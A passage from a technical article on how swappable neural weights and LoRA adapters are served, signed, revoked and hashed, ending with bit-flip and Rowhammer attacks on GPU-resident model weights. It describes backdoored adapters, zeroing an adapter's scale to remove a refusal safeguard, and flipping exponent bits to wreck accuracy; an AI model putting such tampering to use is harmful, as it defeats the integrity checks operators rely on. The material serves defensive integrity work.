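Only the interface network's weights come from the store. The state network and the small network that produces the query have ordinary weights, which stay fixed after training. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a full counterpart of Turing's universal machine would also store the state network's weights, which they left out for simplicity. An integrity check that covered only the store would miss a change to the network that produces the query, and such a change could have the same effect as exchanging the keys.

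Only training changes the store, adjusting its keys and programs gradually along with all the other weights. After training, the network only reads the store, unlike systems with fast weights or test-time training, which change weights during use. An operator could in principle put the whole store in read-only memory, as ENIAC's operators did with the machine's instructions in 1948. The working weights still need writable memory, because the network computes a new set at every step.

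### What several programs gained over one

The first tests used small artificial tasks that were already standard for the Neural Turing Machine. Le and colleagues gave the store two programs, on the reasoning that even a simple task has a phase of taking in data and a phase of producing the answer, which call for different uses of the data memory. They trained each network five times, picked the best result, and tested it on 1,000 sequences, most of them longer than those in training. The scores are the average number of wrong bits per sequence:

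| Task | Neural Turing Machine | With two stored programs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeat copy | 405.10 | 366.69 |
| Associative recall | 7.66 | 1.35 |
| Dynamic n-grams | 132.59 | 127.68 |
| Priority sort | 24.41 | 20.00 |
| Long copy | 16.04 | 0.02 |

In associative recall, the network receives a series of items, then one of them again, and must output the item that followed it. Training used two to six items and the test used six to twenty. In long copy, the network must reproduce a sequence of up to 40 items in training and 200 in the test. The stored programs made a large difference on these two tasks and a modest one on three others.

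For associative recall, the version with two programs had fewer weights than the original (51,364 compared with 62,218), so the improvement did not come from a bigger network. Switching between programs mattered, because a version that always mixed the two in equal shares did worse. Another version, which produced the shares directly without keys, learned quickly at first but stopped improving before eliminating its errors.

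Another test combined several tasks in one sequence. The Neural Turing Machine could learn copying and associative recall separately, but failed when one followed the other. It tended to keep using the data memory in the way that suited one of the tasks. The network with stored programs changed its mixture of programs when a new task began.

For a test closer to ordinary language, Le and colleagues used bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with 20 types of question. They attached the program store to the Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine. Over ten training runs, the average error was 5.6% with four programs, 7.5% with two and 9.7% with one. The original Differentiable Neural Computer had an error of 16.7%, so more than half of the improvement came from changes other than using multiple programs. The best single run had an error of 3.3% and met the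 5% error threshold on every type except basic induction, where it got about half the answers wrong.

Le and colleagues also tested whether separate programs would protect a network from forgetting. They trained it on four tasks in succession, without going back to earlier ones. Each head had six programs, and the Gumbel-softmax function pushed nearly the whole share onto one of them, in the hope that each task would use its own program and leave the rest unchanged. The network remembered more than the Neural Turing Machine did, by 10 to 40% per task. It still copied perfectly after learning repeat copy, a similar task, but its accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply after the other task changes, so separate slots did not fully isolate the programs. Training on a new task may therefore invalidate an earlier test of another task, and a signature certifying such a test should cover one particular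 version of the whole network.

These experiments were small and are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a network can learn which weights to load and when, without a programmer assigning programs to tasks.

### Building programs from parts

Storing whole programs takes a lot of space. *Neurocoder*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022, instead stores parts of programs and assembles them into a program for each input.

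The parts rely on a simple fact about matrices: a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers gives a full table. The column (1, 2) and the row (3, 1), for example, give a table with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 numbers are enough to produce a million. A single product of this kind can express only a simple pattern, but a sum of several can express more. In *Neurocoder*, the sum is

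P = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each u is a column, each vᵀ is a row and each σ is a number that determines how much their product counts. Three separate memories store the columns, the rows and the numbers. The controller retrieves each part by soft selection, so even a single column is usually a mixture of several stored ones.

The controller now also selects the parts over several rounds, and what it fetches in one round influences the next. It favors slots that it has used little so far, which is another way to avoid program collapse. This requires a record of slot usage that changes while the network runs, even though the stored parts do not.

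A small network now computes each key from the contents of its slot, so the keys are no longer independent numbers. The network updates them after every round of training. They provide none of a hash's assurance despite a slight resemblance, because the network learns to compress each slot into a few numbers useful for searching, and many different slots could share a key.

The last step adds a fixed table of ordinary weights, R, in a proportion that depends on the input:

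working weights = P + g × σₘᵢₙ × R

Here g is between 0 and 1, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest of the σ values, which keeps R's contribution small. Some experiments did not include R.

On CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, Neurocoder needed about a tenth as many parameters as the Neural Stored-program Memory and was up to 7% more accurate. Neurocoder also reduced forgetting. After learning five pairs of image classes in succession, a network was 70% accurate with Neurocoder and 55% accurate without it. However, Neurocoder's working weights are harder to check against the store, because no slot contains a complete program to compare them with. In the Neural Stored-program Memory, a very high strength at least brings the working weights close to one stored program.

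### Adapters on a fixed base

The form of weight-swapping now in wide use is simpler. A company that wants a language model for many tasks keeps one large base model and trains a small adapter for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the common kind. Training leaves the base weights W₀ unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + BA

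W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. A scale factor, α/r, usually multiplies BA.

For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted models then took about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

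One of the two ways to run an adapter is to merge it, which means computing W₀ + BA once and using the result as an ordinary weight matrix. This adds no work when the model runs. To change tasks, the system subtracts BA and adds the product of another pair, B′A′. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction restores W₀, but computers round their results. A machine that kept three significant digits would add 0.00456 to a base weight of 1.00 and get 1.00, then subtract 0.00456 and get 0.995. Real machines work in binary, but the same kind of error can occur, so a base model may no longer match its original hash after a legitimate switch. Keeping a clean copy of W₀ avoids the problem but takes more memory.

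The alternative is to leave the adapter separate. For an input x,

Wx = W₀x + BAx

so the system can compute the two terms on their own and add the results. W₀, B and A then stay in memory exactly as their makers supplied them, provided that the system has not converted them to another number format. For integrity checking this is a considerable advantage, and it came about for reasons of speed.

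### Moving adapters in and out of the GPU

GPUs, the processors that run most large models, work most efficiently on many requests at once. If each request needs a different merged model, the GPU cannot process them together. With separate adapters, the system can compute W₀x for the whole batch and then add the right BAx for each request. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, describes a system called Punica that adds the BAx terms with a custom GPU routine, which handles different adapters in one operation.

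GPU memory is too small to hold thousands of adapters. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all of them in the server's main memory and copies only those that the current batch needs to the GPU. While one batch is running, it uses the queue of waiting requests to predict which adapters the next batch will need and starts loading them. On one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A system that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was faster only when there were very few adapters.

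The memory layout in S-LoRA resembles that of a stored-program computer. While a language model generates text, it keeps a record of earlier words, called the KV cache, which grows with every word. Sheng and colleagues put the KV cache and the adapters in a single pool, divided into pages of equal size. A page that holds part of an adapter may hold part of a user's conversation a moment later. The layout wastes little space, but it mixes the weights that determine the model's behaviour with constantly changing data, and it has no equivalent of the marker digit in the First Draft.

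In *Predictive-LoRA*, Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that copying a rank-64 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights from main memory to the GPU took about 28 to 45 milliseconds. Such an adapter takes up more than 100 megabytes. Their system forecasts demand from past requests and loads popular adapters in advance, which cut the median delay for an adapter that was not yet on the GPU from 68 milliseconds to 22. Operators who use such a system will not want an integrity check that adds those 46 milliseconds back.

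Adapters may also come from further away than main memory. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a service that ran 25 adapted models on one GPU and fetched each adapter from storage when a request for it arrived. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, studied a company with more than a thousand adapters in production, where the five most popular received over 70% of the requests. They spread the adapters over a group of servers. When a server lacks the adapter a request needs, it copies the adapter from another server's memory over a fast network. This takes about as long as copying from its own main memory, whereas they found local disks too slow. The server therefore runs an adapter copied from another machine's memory, where it may have changed since anyone checked the original file.

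### Who chooses an adapter, and who checks it

Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, surveyed 62 systems for running many variants of one model, half of them from 2026. Their main experiments used a median of 20 adapters, though ten systems reported some test with 1,000 or more. Several widely used serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, can load and unload adapters without restarting. Anyone with access to that function can change which adapters are available while the service is running.

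In almost all of these systems, each request specifies an adapter by name. This is hard selection, and it makes checking simpler because an operator can look up the expected hash under the same name. But a few newer systems are closer to the neural program store. MoLoRA chooses an adapter for each token (a word or piece of a word). DyMerge-LoRA combines several adapters on the GPU for a single request, and AdaFuse merges the selected adapters into the base model for each token. If designs like these become more common, so will soft selection and its difficulties.

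Some platforms also produce new adapter versions continuously, as part of training. Kliukovkin notes that researchers have barely studied how to roll back to an earlier version in such a system. If the correct version changes every few minutes, a server's freshness check also needs some way to tell a deliberate rollback from an attacker's replay of an old version.

Nothing in the survey indicates that any of the 62 systems was evaluated for integrity. Only one had trust as a design goal, and it aimed to keep intermediate results private when several machines share the computation. None dealt with admitting untrusted adapters. Kliukovkin connects this to a gap between two fields: security researchers have studied adapters with hidden back doors, but nobody has linked that work to the systems that serve adapters. The evidence is indirect because the survey focused on performance comparisons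 and did not record integrity tests as a category. It also left out LoRATEE, which keeps private adapters inside protected hardware, because Kliukovkin could not obtain the full paper.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, November 2026) is an exception. It describes a service built for a single adapter, running in a virtual machine that Intel hardware isolates from the cloud operator. The customer and the adapter's owner each verify an attestation before releasing any secrets. The program that loads the model hashes the base weights and the decrypted adapter in memory, then passes those same bytes to the software that runs the model. It never reopens the file, which removes the gap between verifying a file and loading it. In tests with three models, the receiver rejected every altered package, whether the mismatch was in the identifier, hash,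 key or size.

Li and colleagues also check the adapter's rank and scale, because a correct adapter can be present and do nothing. When they set the scale to zero, the model's output matched, token for token, its output with the adapter switched off. If an adapter makes a model refuse dangerous requests, setting the scale to zero would remove that protection without changing a byte of B or A. Kliukovkin reports that llama.cpp, another serving program, lets each request set its own scale, so the operator may not control it.

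Li and colleagues ran their protected system entirely on an ordinary processor, and their largest model, with 8 billion weights, took an average of 11 seconds per request. The protective layer added only about a quarter of a second, so verification was not the main cause of the delay. In a separate comparison, a GPU generated text about 37 times as fast. Li and colleagues did not try batching several adapters, which they say would require separate keys and a separate KV cache for each customer. The systems that serve thousands of adapters therefore remain separate from the one that verifies its adapter.

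| | Stored-program computer | Neural program store | Adapter serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine looks up | One word of memory, by its number | Sets of weights or parts of them, by how well their keys match a query | One adapter, by name |
| Who or what chooses | The running program | The controller, at every step | Usually the sender of the request |
| Who or what may write to the store | Loaders, the operating system, and any program with permission | The training procedure | The operator, and anyone else who can load adapters |
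| Whether the machine runs a stored item | Yes, an exact copy | Generally not, because it runs a mixture | Yes if the adapter stays separate, no if the system merges it |

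## Signing weights and checking them at each swap

An adapter kept separate from its base model stays identical to its original file, so the tools for signing ordinary software can protect it with few changes. But even an intact adapter can do the wrong thing if the server uses it incorrectly. The check at each swap therefore also has to confirm that the server is attaching the adapter to the right base model, at the right strength, and that its maker hasn't withdrawn that version.

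### From publisher to GPU

A released model is usually a folder that contains the weights, often split into several files, along with smaller files such as the configuration. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for signing such folders, developed by a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format is suitable for models of any type and size, so it also works for adapters. A signed model reaches the GPU as follows:

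1. The publisher's software lists the files in the folder and hashes each one. The result is a manifest, which pairs every file's path with its hash.
2. The software signs the manifest.
3. The publisher uploads the folder together with the signature.
4. The user downloads both, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The user's software verifies the signature and checks that it comes from the expected signer.
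6. If everything matches, the server reads the weights into main memory and copies them to the GPU.

Signing a single manifest that lists the hash of every weight file protects against mixing files from different releases. Suppose a model's weights fill two files, and an attacker replaces the second with its version from an earlier release. If the publisher had signed each file separately, both signatures would still be valid. With a signed manifest, the check fails because the older file's hash does not match the one listed.

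In April 2025, Google launched the first stable version of the signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs models in its Granite family and gives users a command for checking them. The user has to specify which IBM e-mail address should have signed the model, because an attacker can also produce a valid signature, but only under a different address. The command skips two items that belong to the version-control system, so it would not detect changes to them.

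The format seems to have changed little in 2026. The library version listed in May, *model-signing 1.1.1*, accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates and keys held in hardware, as well as the keyless method its developers recommend.

### Signing without a long-lived key

With an ordinary key pair, anyone who steals the private key can sign models until the owner notices and users stop accepting the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, shortens that period to minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. The developer or the training system logs in with an existing account. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that is tied to that identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate go into a public log.

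The log is meant to expose misuse. If an insider signs an unapproved model in the company's name, the log will contain an entry the company did not expect. But the company will notice only if someone is watching the log, and only after the model has been signed. An attacker who takes over the account can also obtain a genuine certificate, so much of the risk shifts from a stolen key to a stolen login.

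OpenSSF has proposed that model hosting sites automatically sign each upload with the uploader's identity and control who may sign for an organisation. This would make signatures far more common, but the signature on a small adapter from an unknown account would show little more than which account uploaded it.

Software can also verify signatures automatically when a service starts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that does this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on many machines. The operator specifies the model's location, its signature and the expected signer, and the tool verifies the model at deployment. This works for a model that doesn't change between deployments, but an adapter loaded after deployment needs a separate check.

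### What an adapter's signature should cover

The simple unit that computes "and" or "or" depending on b shows how an intact adapter can go wrong. Suppose b is −0.5 in the base model, and the adapter adds −1.0 to turn "or" into "and".

| What the server runs | b | What the unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | −0.5 | "or" |
| Base model with the adapter | −1.5 | "and" |
| The same, with the adapter's scale set to 0 | −0.5 | "or" |
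| The same, with the scale set to 2 | −2.5 | always 0 |
| The adapter on a later base model, where b is already −1.5 | −2.5 | always 0 |

The adapter's hash and signature are valid in every row that includes it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that adapters need a cryptographic binding to their base model. They add that current attestation systems cannot cover a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates assembled while a service runs.

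An operator can create the binding by signing a list of approved adapters. Each entry would contain hashes of the adapter's manifest and the base model's manifest, along with the scale, rank, target layers and version number. The server verifies the list's signature once. At each swap, it only has to hash the adapter and compare the hash and settings with the entry.

Some of this information already comes with the adapter. In PEFT, a common adapter format, a configuration file next to the weights contains the scale, the target layers and the name of the base model. The manifest covers this file too. But the name can later refer to a different release, so the approved list should identify the base model by its hash.

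The server also has to use the settings on the list. *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for the serving program vLLM, shows several ways it might not. An operator can restrict adapters to certain layers when starting the server, which switches off the rest of a signed adapter. For some models, whoever loads an adapter must declare which of two layouts its weights have. vLLM does not check the declaration against the file, and a wrong one causes no error at loading but makes the model produce garbage. vLLM also allows only one adapter per prompt, so if a prompt contains both an image and audio, each with its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither.

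Checking the file would miss all of these, so the comparison should use the settings in effect when the model runs, as Li and colleagues did for rank and scale.

### Withdrawing an adapter

Suppose version 5 of an adapter sometimes reveals private data, and its maker has since issued versions 6 and 7. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so to keep it out, the server can store the highest version number it has accepted, here 7, and refuse anything lower. The version number has to come from the operator's list, because in June 2025 metadata such as a model's version was still only planned for the OpenSSF format.

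If version 7 turns out to be faulty, an operator can return to version 6 by approving its weights again under the number 8. The higher number distinguishes this deliberate rollback from a replay, which would have a lower number than the current version. This rule would also work for training platforms that produce a new version every few minutes.

If the stored number is in an ordinary file, an attacker can restore an old copy of that file along with the old adapter. A Trusted Platform Module can hold a counter that software can increase but not decrease, which prevents this on a single machine. A large service also has to keep the counters on all its servers synchronized.

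Sometimes the newest version is dangerous and no replacement exists yet. The operator then needs a revocation list of banned hashes, and each server needs the current list. An attacker who can block updates could keep a server on an old list indefinitely unless every list has an expiry time. But if lists expire, a server that loses its connection must eventually stop loading adapters or accept the risk of using an outdated list.

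Revocation must also reach copies already in main memory or on a GPU, because a ban on new downloads alone would leave them in use. If a conversation began under the banned adapter, its KV cache also contains results computed with that adapter. Removing the adapter's influence completely requires discarding those results too.

An adapter's name is a poor way to identify its weights. For training systems that update an adapter continuously, vLLM has an option to replace the adapter's weights while keeping its name. Two requests with the same adapter name can then use different weights, so logs should record the hash of the weights.

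### Who may load an adapter

vLLM's web interface for loading adapters at run time is off by default and requires two settings. According to vLLM's *Security*, loading adapters this way "is not a secure operation", and operators should limit it to trusted administrators. The documented request contains a name for the adapter and the path to its files. It has no field for a hash or a signature, and nothing in the documented procedure makes vLLM verify one.

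The server's access key does little to separate administrators from customers. Once the operator turns on run-time loading, any client with the key to request text can also load and unload adapters. Another address on the same server updates the model's weights and requires no key. vLLM recommends putting a gateway in front of the server to block everything except the functions customers need. NVIDIA similarly advises keeping the loading interface of Dynamo, its own serving system, on a trusted administrative network.

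A request can also trigger loading indirectly. Operators can install a resolver, a small program that runs when a request names an adapter the server does not have. One resolver supplied with vLLM looks in a local folder, and another downloads from a list of repositories on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. vLLM's documentation describes remote downloading as insecure and unsuitable for production.

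Resolvers are nevertheless a good place for a check. According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, operators can write their own resolvers, which may fetch adapters from any source. Such a resolver could download the files, hash them, check the hashes against the approved list and refuse to return an adapter that fails. However, a resolver returns a path, not the weights, and vLLM then opens the files at that path, so no other program can have write access to the folder.

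These parts make it possible to separate the authority to change the list from the authority to trigger a load. A customer's request can trigger a swap, but only to an adapter that an administrator has approved. The administrator still has to judge what the adapter does before approving it. Red Hat (2026) demonstrated an adapter with a hidden back door running under vLLM, and signing that adapter would not have changed its behaviour.

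### How long a check takes

Hashing has to read every byte, so the time it takes grows with the size of the file. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each. That is 500,000 gigabytes in 180,000 to 360,000 seconds, or about 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At 2 gigabytes per second, a 35-megabyte adapter takes

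0.035 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 0.0175 s, or 17.5 milliseconds

and a 100-gigabyte model takes 50 seconds.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured a slower hashing rate on the processor. Its largest model, GPT2-XL, occupied 8.6 gigabytes and took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. Hashing this model on the GPU with SHA3 was 269 times as fast. If the 26 seconds were also for SHA3, the GPU hashed the model in about a tenth of a second, at a rate of 89 gigabytes per second.

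| | Speed | 35 MB adapter | 100 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing on a processor, slowest case in Gan and Ghodsi | 0.33 GB/s | 106 ms | 5 minutes |
| Hashing on a processor, from Spoczynski and Melara's estimate | 2 GB/s | 17.5 ms | 50 s |
| Copying to the GPU at the connection's full speed | 32 GB/s | 1.1 ms | 3.1 s |
| Hashing on the GPU, derived from Gan and Ghodsi | 89 GB/s | 0.4 ms | 1.1 s |

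Real copying is slower than the table suggests. Ni and colleagues needed 28 to 45 milliseconds to copy an adapter of just over 100 megabytes. Hashing 100 megabytes on a processor at 2 gigabytes per second takes another 50 milliseconds, which would cancel the 46 milliseconds their system saved by loading popular adapters in advance. On the GPU, the same hash would take about 1 millisecond at the full rate. A small adapter probably would not reach that rate, because there is less work to run in parallel. With another hash function, SHA-256, and a smaller model, the GPU was only 11 times as fast as the processor.

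Signatures add a roughly fixed amount of time. Signing on the GPU took Gan and Ghodsi about 9 milliseconds for a model with a single hash. If verification takes about as long, verifying a separate signature at every swap would take far longer than hashing a small adapter on the GPU. That is a practical reason to verify the signature on the approved list once and compare only hashes afterwards.

### Between the check and the GPU

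Usually, the processor hashes the weights in main memory and the server then copies them to the GPU. Anyone who can change the file before the server reopens it, alter main memory or interfere with the copying can replace the weights after they have passed the check. Some servers save time by loading weights directly from storage to the GPU, which they could not do if the processor had to check the weights first.

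Hashing on the GPU checks the weights where the model runs. A conventional hash function works through a file from start to finish, which suits a GPU badly. Both research teams therefore use hash trees, whose blocks can be hashed by thousands of GPU threads at the same time. In Sentry, each thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes. A model's layers are usually scattered around GPU memory, so a look-up table tells each thread where its block begins. For GPT2-XL, this method needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for gathering the layers into one place first.

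The root of a hash tree over the weights in GPU memory differs from an ordinary hash of the file they came from, so the publisher must add the root and the block size to the signed record. Sentry produces such a record when the publisher signs the model. If a server converts the weights to a more compact number format before running them, the publisher's root no longer matches, and someone has to approve a new one for the converted weights.

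Spoczynski and Melara wrote hashing routines for Intel GPUs and connected them to PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They report that the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model falls from minutes to seconds. They also describe checks that take less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require processing over 1,000 gigabytes per second. That is more than eleven times the rate derived from Gan and Ghodsi's measurements, so it is better to treat the sub-millisecond figure as a target.

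Their work does not yet close the gap. The PyTorch loader they print reads the file to hash it, then opens it again to load the model into main memory, so an attacker could change the file between the two reads. For models too large for one GPU, their method hashes each piece and removes it from GPU memory before continuing with the next. The server must load the pieces again to run the model, and the second copy may differ from the first. Splitting the model across several GPUs and leaving each piece in place after the check would avoid this.

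Spoczynski and Melara list two other parts of the design, attestation and tamper-proof verification, as awaiting TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a protected virtual machine to the GPU. Without it, an attacker who controls the server's operating system could replace the checking program with one that always reports success. Gan and Ghodsi point out that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already support protected execution, which could complement their method. Their threat model covers only changes made before the weights reach the GPU, and neither design detects a bit that flips on the GPU after the check.

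### Checking an adapter without seeing it

A hash comparison requires the actual weights, but an adapter's owner may not want to hand them over before payment. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Roy, Potash and Villagra (2025), in *ZKLoRA*, use such proofs to test a hidden adapter with a customer's base model in three steps:

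1. The customer runs the base model. At each layer with an adapter, the customer sends the layer's input x to the adapter's owner, who computes BAx and returns it. The customer adds the result to W₀x and continues.
2. For each adapted layer, the owner produces a proof that the returned numbers are the correct output of the hidden matrices B and A.
3. The customer verifies the proofs and rejects the whole adapter if any of them fails.

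Roy and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 80 adapted matrices each, using three short sequences as input. Verifying a proof took one to two seconds per matrix, and producing one took an average of 31 to 74 seconds, depending on the model. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 80 adapted matrices, the proofs would take about an hour if the owner produced them one after another, and the preparatory step would take over an hour more. The method is therefore far too slow to run at every swap, but it could be useful once, before a purchase.

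The proof shows only that the owner did the multiplication correctly. Matrices full of zeros would pass, so the customer has to judge from the model's output whether the adapter is any good. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs came from a particular base model. The customer knows they did, having run the model, but an outsider does not. Roy and colleagues leave a cryptographic commitment to those inputs for future work. After the purchase, the customer still needs to check that the delivered file contains the same matrices used in the proof, and can then add the file's hash to the approved list.

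Related proofs address other claims about hidden weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025), confusingly first called zkLoRA, proves that someone followed the prescribed steps when training an adapter. Shang and Chen (2026) prove that a modified model differs from a trusted base only within a set limit, for example by a change of low rank. This could help with merged adapters, whose combined weights no longer match either original hash, but a small change can still be harmful.

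### Choosing a signature scheme after December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics but did not name any algorithm (Anthropic, 2026). The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, rest on different mathematics and are not affected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

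Model-signing systems, including Sentry, commonly use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. The statement does not specify whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms, but a publisher choosing a scheme for weights that will be used for years has little reason to rely on ECDSA alone. Signatures from ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, take up a few thousand bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the usual form of ECDSA, but the difference is negligible next to a 35-megabyte adapter.

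ML-DSA is based on lattices, on which Anthropic has recently published separate papers. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve, and regards the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A cautious publisher could sign each manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions. A verifier that requires both signatures remains safe if one scheme fails. The OpenSSF format already accepts several kinds of keys with the same hashing method, so adopting a new scheme need not change the manifests.

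Old weights need new signatures, but publishers do not have to hash them again. A publisher can verify the old signature on a manifest now, while forging one is presumably still difficult, and then sign the same manifest with the new scheme. If the weights have changed in the meantime, users will detect the change when they check the weights' hashes against the manifest. An approved list that identifies base models by hash also remains correct, because the hashes stay the same.

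Publishers should do this before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, an attacker could sign a new, backdated manifest, and users could not tell it from a genuine one by the signature alone. Users must also eventually stop accepting the old scheme, or an attacker will use it. Keyless signing has the same problem, because its certificates and log also depend on signatures.

Replacing keys in hardware is harder. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the US National Security Agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The keys behind secure boot and attestation are often built into a server's chips or firmware. If the manufacturer cannot update them, a server could verify every adapter with a new signature scheme while its own attestation still depended on an old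 one.

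## Keeping weights unchanged in memory while the model runs

A check at loading compares the weights with a reference only once. If a bit in GPU memory changes later, the server keeps computing with the changed weight, and the signature on the original file remains valid. A server may keep the same base model in memory for weeks, so nearly all the time in which the weights could change comes after the check.

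### What one bit can do to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. They represent the value

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has the sign 0, the exponent 14 (01110 in binary) and the fraction 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit that flips | New weight |
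|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Changing it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. (A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an error value instead.) The network then adds this weight's huge product to many normal ones, which now barely affect the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

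Bit flips do less damage to models that store their weights as 8-bit integers. If a stored 3 represents a weight of 0.03, flipping its sign bit gives −125, which represents −1.25. This error is large, but much smaller than a 65,536-fold one.

However, such models usually keep a few small tables of numbers at higher precision. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped single random bits in these tables and in the 8-bit weights. In ResNet18, an image-recognition network, a flip in a high-precision table lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights did not lower it. The high-precision tables made up 0.2% of the bits in some of their image networks, so an operator could recheck these tables much more often than the rest with little extra computation.

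### Rowhammer reaches the GPU

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip. The program needs no permission to use those neighbouring rows and never writes to them, so making the weights read-only does not prevent the attack.

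Researchers have known of the effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. To prevent it, newer memory chips give extra refreshes to rows next to frequently accessed ones, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around this.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and switched its error correction off. They found only eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested.

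Lin and colleagues tested the eight bit flips they had found on five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, as customers of some cloud services do, and the attacker tried to get the victim's weights stored where the flips occurred. When a flip hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, accuracy fell from an average of 71% to below 0.1%, and in the worst case from 80% to 0.02%. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. None of the eight flips could hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, but they expected a longer search to find some that could.

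Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. NVIDIA responded by recommending that customers turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that error correction reduced usable memory by about 6.5% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

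### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

A small version of such a code shows how. Suppose the data bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The memory adds three check bits, each of which makes the number of ones in its group even. The first group contains data bits 1, 2 and 4, the second contains bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third contains bits 2, 3 and 4. The check bits here are 0, 1 and 0. An eighth bit, also 0, makes the total number of ones even. When a program reads the data, the memory controller repeats all four checks:

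| Data bits that flipped | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass | pass | Correct data |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | fail | The controller repairs bit 3, the only bit in groups 2 and 3 but not 1 |
| 3 and 4 | fail | pass | pass | pass | The controller reports an error that it cannot repair |
| 2, 3 and 4 | pass | pass | fail | fail | The controller "repairs" the third check bit and returns wrong data |

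With two flips, the total is even again while another check fails, which can't happen with a single flip. With three flips, the pattern is the same as if only the third check bit had flipped. The controller flips that bit too, reports a successful repair and passes on data with three errors.

ECC protects against accidental bit flips, because two or more rarely occur in the same small block. The check bits use no key, so anyone can compute them. ECC worked against GPUHammer because no two of the eight flips, which were scattered over four banks, fell in the same block.

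### GPUThor and flips that ECC cannot repair

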